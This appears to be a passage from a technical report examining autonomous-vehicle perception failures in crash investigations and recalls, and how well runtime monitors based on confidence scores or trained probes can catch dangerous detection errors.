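Tesla wrote afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. That statement led to the story that the system mistook the trailer for sky, but the system may have missed the trailer without confidently labelling it "sky". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added that the radar ignored objects that looked like overhead road signs, to avoid false braking. If so, the radar's part in the failure came from a deliberate rule that accepted some misses in return for fewer false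 alarms.

In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so the system neither braked nor warned the driver. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It did not blame the system's confidence or the bright sky. Better uncertainty estimates might have helped if the network had represented the trailer at all, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

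### The 2023 Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

When Cruise recalled 950 cars, it said the collision detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side collision, so the planner worked as designed but acted on wrong information. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout. The system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

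The crash combined a wrong output about the type of collision with something close to a missed detection of the person under the car. Cruise did not publish a confidence score for either. A low score for the collision type could have kept the car where it was if the system defaulted to staying put when unsure. A monitor that handed control to a planner using the same mistaken perception would not have helped.

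### Recalls over objects that the car had detected

Several crashes that look like perception failures happened after the car had detected the object. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo attributed the crashes in its recall to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move. In May 2024, another Waymo car drove into a telephone pole. Waymo reported that its software had given the pole a low "damage score", meaning that the planner underestimated the harm of hitting it. The software could have been correctly confident that the object was a pole and the car still have hit it.

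Waymo's recall of about 1,200 cars in May 2025 concerned collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Such barriers can be hard to detect because they are thin, but the recall did not include confidence scores that would show whether the cars had missed them. A Tesla moving under its remote-control feature failed to detect a gate arm across a car park exit, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its inquiry into the feature because the incidents were rare and minor. Tesla had already issued updates that made its cars better at recognising blocked cameras.

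The phrase "high confidence" appears in one recent recall. *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes an inquiry into the robotaxi company Avride that NHTSA opened in May 2026. The agency counted 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A safety operator was in the driver's seat each time.

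Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles that August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company says the cause was that the system "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This concerns planning, because it describes the choice of a manoeuvre. Avride did not quantify the confidence or explain whether the cars had detected the vehicles they steered towards.

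Avride's recall remedy restricted sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes whenever the system identified a potential conflict with other traffic. Such rules can apply regardless of the planner's confidence, but they still need perception to detect the other vehicle. The recall covers only sideways manoeuvres, so it doesn't explain the crashes into stopped vehicles and stationary objects.

### Tesla's poor-visibility monitor

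Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car using cameras while the driver watches the road. NHTSA's main inquiry into Tesla concerns FSD's degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when something such as glare or dust impairs the cameras and then warn the driver. Tesla added the system when it began to drop radar in 2021.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are the clearest silent failures in the official record, because the perception system missed an object and the monitor gave no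 timely warning.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is the closest any of these inquiries comes to a catch rate, but it is weak evidence because it is the company's own estimate, the affected crashes might still have happened, and there is no false-alarm rate.

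In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and investigators are examining six more incidents. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how the system identifies an obscured view (giving confidence scores as an example), what confidence threshold triggers each alert, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases there were for two versions of the monitor. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because even a monitor with a high catch rate is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

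Another question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including the one about alert thresholds (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The thresholds may never be made public, since Tesla requested confidential treatment for its answers when NHTSA asked about its robotaxis in 2025. No public version of those answers was available, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

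### openpilot and stopped vehicles

In September 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into comma.ai, which sells a device that owners attach to their car's windscreen. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that steers the car and, on some models, also controls its speed. As Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, the inquiry covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured 11 others.

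NHTSA's early assessment is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead, which does not establish whether perception or planning failed. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company behind openpilot warns that a stationary vehicle in the lane can affect the software's performance and that it deliberately limits how hard the software can brake. A car with openpilot could therefore detect a parked vehicle correctly and still hit it.

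One of the fatal crashes appears to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seat. The device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, so the crash may be weak evidence about comma.ai's own software.

It isn't certain that openpilot was in control in all five crashes. According to Lambert, NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was "on or engaged" in "multiple crashes". But a device can be switched on without driving the car, as the trade publication 汽车商业评论 points out in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). On some models, openpilot only steers, while the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking. An investigator would have to establish which system was responsible for stopping the car before asking how confident it was.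 The drivers' role is also unclear, because the company tells them to stay ready to take over at all times but advertises software that can drive "for hours without intervention".

### Why crash files can't give a catch rate

In all these cases, any monitor that was running failed to prevent the crash. That doesn't show that monitors usually fail, because a successful warning normally leaves no crash to investigate. Suppose a monitor catches 990 of 1,000 dangerous errors (99%) and the car stops safely each time, but the other 10 errors cause crashes. Investigators would see 10 crashes and 10 monitor failures, exactly as they would if the system had made only 10 dangerous errors and the monitor had missed them all.

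The crash files are also incomplete. Citing the NTSB, Consumer Reports says in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance from a social media post two weeks later. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but Ford had not designed that system to transmit crash data. Senator Markey's office says that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the files. NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting of the poor-visibility crashes.

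To measure how confident a system was in its errors, investigators would need its confidence scores from ordinary driving as well as from crashes, including scores for errors that caused no crash. Manufacturers may have such records, but none of these inquiries has made them public.

### Crash rates

A series of crash investigations can make automated driving look more dangerous than it is. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

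That is the company's own analysis, and it covers driverless cars that combine cameras, radar and LiDAR. It isn't evidence that FSD or openpilot is safe, because those systems rely on a human supervisor. The inquiries into those systems count crashes without the distance driven, so they don't give a crash rate either. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help in calculating one.

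Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare per mile. Crashes killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, so 270 million miles at the same rate would mean about three deaths. With so few expected, even a large difference in death rates could be due to chance.

Injury crashes also don't include every dangerous error. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. All the affected cars had the update by 17 November 2025, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update was complete. NHTSA has not yet established whether the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals or recognised them and drove on.

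## What share of dangerous errors a monitor can catch

Crash files leave out the errors that a monitor caught in time, so a catch rate has to come from tests in which researchers know where the perception system went wrong. The useful figure is the share of potentially harmful errors that the monitor flags at a false-alarm rate the vehicle can tolerate. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In the LiDAR tests by Yatbaz and colleagues, a monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score flagged 98% of the frames with missed road users but also flagged 99% of the other frames.

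### A formula and its ceiling

A perception system makes several kinds of error, and a monitor rarely catches them all equally well. If $w_k$ is the share of dangerous errors that belong to kind $k$, and $c_k(a)$ is the monitor's catch rate for that kind at a false-alarm rate of $a$, the total catch rate is

$$C(a)=\sum_k w_k\,c_k(a).$$

The table shows a hypothetical mix of 1,000 dangerous errors, with invented catch rates for a confidence-based monitor.

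| Kind of error | Number | Catch rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object without a box | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong class | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Wrong depth | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 23% | 230 |

If another system made 200 misses, 600 class errors and 200 depth errors, the same monitor would catch 41% of these errors. In the first mix, even a monitor that caught every class error and every depth error would catch only 50% of all errors.

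Other errors do have a score, but one that looks like the score of a correct output. Suppose that a share $u$ of all errors has the same score distribution as the correct outputs. A threshold that flags a share $a$ of correct outputs then also flags a share $a$ of these errors. At best, the monitor catches all the remaining errors, so

$$C(a)\le(1-u)+ua .$$

With $u=0.4$ and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the ceiling is $0.60+0.02=62\%$. Even this ideal monitor would have to flag 87.5% of the correct outputs to catch 95% of the errors. Its AUROC would still be 0.80, because it ranks 60% of the errors perfectly and the other 40% at chance. A monitor can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still be unable to distinguish a large group of errors from correct outputs.

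Missed objects that have no score lower the ceiling slightly further, because no threshold can flag them even by chance. If they made up half of the 40%, the ceiling would be 61%. The drop is small because an uninformative score flags few errors at a low false-alarm rate.

The share $u$ depends on both the score and the errors, so a monitor with a second source of information can have a higher ceiling. Nagao and Machida derive a similar ceiling for combined detectors, set by the errors that all the detectors share.

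### Counting frames or encounters

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those 14 frames last 1.4 seconds.

Suppose a detector misses stopped vehicles in 20% of frames. If each miss were independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about one in six billion. A detector that finds the same 80% of vehicles in every frame and never finds the others has the same miss rate per frame, but one in five of its encounters with a stopped vehicle ends in a crash.

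Real detectors tend to miss an object in several consecutive frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object is correlated over time because it depends mainly on properties of the object and its surroundings. In simulations described in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect on collisions than the share of frames in which a vehicle was detected. Increasing that share prevented more collisions only up to about 75%.

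The choice of unit changes a monitor's catch rate in the same way. If a monitor flags a random 20% of the frames in each dangerous 14-frame gap, it raises at least one alarm in 96% of the gaps. If it flags every frame in one gap out of five and none in the others, it still flags 20% of the frames but catches only 20% of the gaps. A per-frame false-alarm rate also leaves the number of separate alarms unclear. At ten frames a second, a rate of 5% means 30 wrongly flagged frames a minute, which could be one three-second alarm or 30 brief ones.

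Researchers also have to decide which misses count. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that a test may ignore a single missed frame in the middle of a track if the miss is irrelevant to the driving task. Salvi and colleagues tested monitors that predict misses from the weather, road type, time of day and image quality, and scored them in two ways. When any missed object counted as an error, nearly half of the frames contained one, and a neural network caught about 7% of those frames. When only hazardous misses of a stopped vehicle counted, about 0.6% of the frames, or roughly a dozen, contained an error. The network caught about 85% of these but wrongly rejected 77% of all frames. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor wrongly rejected only 3% but caught none of the hazardous misses.

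### Monitors trained on a detector's misses

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor called KGFP to recognise unsafe photographs, meaning those in which a YOLOv8 detector misses at least one person at a confidence threshold of 0.5. KGFP uses the detector's internal features at three scales and a summary of the photograph from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. Added layers, trained on about 58,000 photographs, turn each of these two sources into a vector of 64 numbers. KGFP accepts the photograph if the angle between the two vectors is small enough and rejects it otherwise.

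The table compares KGFP with three scores that measure how unfamiliar the detector's features are. KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training photograph. ViM measures the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. GRAM checks whether the relations between features stay within their usual range. "New domains" are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

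| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary photographs | AUROC, new domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| ViM | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| KNN | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| KGFP | 0.929 | 0.803 |

On ordinary photographs, the unfamiliarity scores were barely better than chance, because the detector can miss someone even when the photograph isn't unusual. KNN and ViM did better on the new domains, where unusual images and missed people occur together more often.

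KGFP has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on examples of the detector's failures, while the other three monitors were trained only on photographs in which the detector had found everyone. A fairer comparison is with a monitor trained on the same failures but using only DINO's features. In the photographs that monitor accepted, the detector had found 69.1% of the people, compared with 64.3% without a monitor and 84.5% with KGFP. Combining the two sources of features therefore makes a large difference. Replacing KGFP's comparison of angles with an ordinary classifier lowered the figure only slightly, to 83.7%.

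These percentages apply at a "false positive rate" of 5%. Zimmermann and colleagues equate a rate of 0% with accepting every photograph, so a false positive must be a false alarm, in which the monitor rejects a safe photograph.

KGFP cut the share of people whom the detector missed in accepted photographs by 56.6%, from 35.7% to 15.5%. The 56.6% isn't the catch rate, because it doesn't count the people in rejected photographs, but the two shares imply a minimum catch rate. Out of every 1,000 people, the detector found 643 and missed 357. Even if all 643 were in accepted photographs, they would be 84.5% of the people there, so the detector would have missed only 118 people in those photographs. The other 239 missed people, or 67% of the 357, would be in rejected photographs. The true share is probably higher, since rejected photographs also contain people whom the detector found.

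In bad weather, KGFP cut the share of missed people in accepted photographs by only 15.6%, from 33.9% to 28.6%. The same calculation gives a minimum catch rate of 22%. Zimmermann and colleagues used the same threshold as for ordinary photographs and don't report how many safe photographs it rejected, so the false-alarm rate in bad weather may not be 5%.

Across the six new domains, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in accepted photographs, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new domains, but its tables support this figure only for familiar ones.

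KGFP's high AUROC on ordinary photographs may come partly from recognising crowds. If the detector missed 36% of people independently, it would find everyone in 64% of photographs with one person but in only 1% of those with ten. A monitor that estimated the number of people could then do well without any information about whom the detector had missed. Zimmermann and colleagues don't test this. They also don't compare KGFP with the detector's own confidence, so their results don't show how much it improves on a simple confidence threshold.

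TRIM, the LiDAR monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, looks only for road users the detector missed in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead. For each channel in two blocks of the detector, it records the mean, the spread, the maximum and two percentiles of the activations. A small network then looks for patterns across four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and, at a catch rate of 95%, lowered the false-alarm rate from 82% to 76%.

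The network TRIM adds takes only 0.16 milliseconds to run, but TRIM's alarms would be hard to act on. The detector missed a road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. To catch 95% of those, TRIM also flags about 3,870 of the 5,101 frames with no miss, so a vehicle would get an alarm on almost four frames in five. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as a supplement to other evidence.

A version of TRIM that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead had an AUROC of 0.687, close to the 0.692 of the matching version that detected misses in the current frame. This warning could give a vehicle time to slow down. However, Yatbaz and colleagues point out that some errors persist, so the monitor may be detecting a miss that has already begun.

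### What a higher catch rate costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measuring the hazards that a monitor removes, the hazards it leaves and how much it reduces the system's availability. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied a simple version of these measures to a detector that locates runways for landing aircraft. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated test images.

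They combined three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle fit a normal approach. The second checks the image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges. The third checks whether the values in the detector's last layer fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last two are calculated from them.

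| Monitor | Hazards removed | Hazards left | Availability lost | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Detector's last layer | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors but rejected 39% of the images that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves availability too low for a safety-critical system.

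They also describe the monitors as complementary, because together the monitors remove nearly as many hazards as the sum of what each removes alone. But monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern. The checks on position and image properties rejected wrong and correct images at almost the same rate, so on these images they were hardly better than random. Only the check on the detector's last layer was clearly better.

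Dario and colleagues then damaged the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. The check on image properties caught every error on several kinds of damaged image, but only by rejecting all or nearly all of those images. With mild noise, for example, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of these. Dario and colleagues consider these rejections acceptable because such damage is rare.

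With the heaviest noise, the check on the detector's last layer caught only 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs, which is much worse than chance. This is probably because the detector often reported no runway, which left the monitor with nothing to check. On a landing approach, an empty output could itself trigger an alarm, since a runway should be there. That wouldn't work for detecting pedestrians from a car, because roads often have none.

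How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what each alarm triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked this out for simulated robot arms, where the errors were failed tasks and not wrong perception. An alarm stops the arm and restarts the task. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts fails and the monitor catches a share $d$ of these failures. If each catch saves $S$ and each false alarm costs $K$, acting on the alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

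$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{dS}{K}.$$

In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 88% of the failures. Stopping a failing attempt early saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24. For the monitor to help overall, its false-alarm rate had to stay below 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, so ignoring the monitor would have been better. Even for a monitor that caught every failure immediately, the limit would have been only 2.0% to 3.3% in the main tests.

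For a car, a crash is much worse than an unnecessary stop. Suppose that a dangerous error occurs in one encounter out of 100,000, the monitor catches 60% of these errors, and preventing one is worth 10,000 unnecessary stops. The monitor is then worth using as long as it raises false alarms in less than 6% of encounters. If a better detector makes dangerous errors ten times rarer, this limit falls to 0.6%, so the same monitor becomes harder to justify as perception improves.

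### What confidence contributes

Thresholding a network's confidence takes almost no extra computation, since the network already produces it and no second network is needed. Confidence is also a hard baseline to beat. Shin and Kim (2026) observe in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that scores based on a classifier's features are usually worse than its largest softmax probability at picking out wrong labels.

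They also show that, in a classifier with 768 features, this probability responds to a small change in one direction and, to a first approximation, ignores changes in the other 767. Their method, CANARY, removes the main directions from the features, measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class, and combines this measure with the confidence. The combined score ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions, with the largest gains on natural changes such as unusual photographs of familiar objects. Many gains were small. For two versions of one network, the AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the larger gain where confidence alone had ranked errors less well. On image classifiers, confidence alone therefore provides most of the combined score's ability to rank errors. But a detector gives no score to an object it misses, whereas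 every classifier output has one.

Confidence from the 3D network VGGT separates easy cases from hard ones but does little to identify failures among cases of similar confidence. Srinivasan and Nordström found that VGGT's camera positions were grossly wrong for 64% of the least confident quarter of image pairs and 6% of the most confident quarter. Within each quarter, confidence was close to chance at distinguishing failures from successes, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.64, while their trained probe had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. If a system kept only the half of the pairs with the highest confidence, 12.4% of them would be failures, compared with 3.8% if the probe were used to select them.

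The probe did not outperform confidence on every kind of failure, so its catch rate on one test is a poor guide to its catch rate on another. On pairs of indoor photographs, VGGT failed mostly when the camera had barely moved, which makes the direction of movement hard to determine. For these failures, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.44, below chance, while confidence scored 0.64. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached 0.91. VGGT's features therefore contained evidence of these failures too, but the probe had to be trained on examples of them to use it.
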